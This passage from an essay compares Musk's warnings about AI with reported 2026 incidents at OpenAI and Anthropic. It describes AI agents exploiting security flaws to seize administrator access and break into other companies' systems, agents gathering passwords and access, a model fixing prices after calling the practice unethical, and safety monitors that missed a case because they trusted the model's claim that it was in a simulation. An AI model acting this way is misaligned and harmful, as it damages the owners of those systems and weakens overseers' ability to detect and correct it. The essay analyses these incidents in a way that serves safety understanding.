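Something like Musk's "Trojan Horse" appeared in July 2026, though at OpenAI, which he had helped to found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters during a series of tests. Musk imagined a company giving an AI too much access, but these agents got that access by exploiting security flaws.

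### Harm without malice

The same OpenAI agents had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were supposed to be working in isolation on tests of hacking ability. Many were stuck on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, but they rarely gave up, and some searched other companies' computers for answers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

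Anthropic found four incidents of its own in which Claude models attacked real systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic attributed the attacks partly to "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The mistaken connection can't explain every such case. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

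These incidents support what Musk told Herzog, that an AI doesn't need a will of its own to be dangerous. The models had a task, other people's computers seemed to offer a way to complete it, and the owners were harmed as a result. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, makes the incident sound more like rebellion.

In Musk's scenario, a hedge-fund AI starts a war because war is the most profitable plan. The break-in by OpenAI's agents didn't improve their test scores. Some already had the answer they needed and carried on for days because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it. A business test at Anthropic is closer to Musk's scenario. In that test, a model called Claude Fable 5 fixed prices although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. It found a justification, which a machine that cared only about profit wouldn't have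 needed.

The anthill comparison fits less well for a similar reason. Musk's road builders don't think about the ants, whereas Claude Mythos 5, the model in Anthropic's most worrying case, repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite good evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints of reality, it acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the test. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Concern for others affected how these models behaved, but it was too weak, as in Sutskever's comparison with people who love animals and still build the highway.

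OpenAI's account also includes behavior that goes beyond the films' examples, in which some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small, real instance of the resource-gathering that the usual argument about superintelligence predicts. But it happened in tests where the agents were asked to hack and some normal safeguards were switched off, so it doesn't show that an AI with an ordinary job would do the same.

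The damage was also tiny compared with a war or the destruction of humanity. Nobody is known to have died, and people could stop what was happening once they understood it. But they were slow to understand it. OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access in May, and the company connected them to the break-in at Hugging Face only on 20 July. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 records of its models' work, missed a January incident that the company found in August. Its monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour, which check a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

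Anthropic then built a simulated test based on that case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so nobody knows how often they would do it on a real system.
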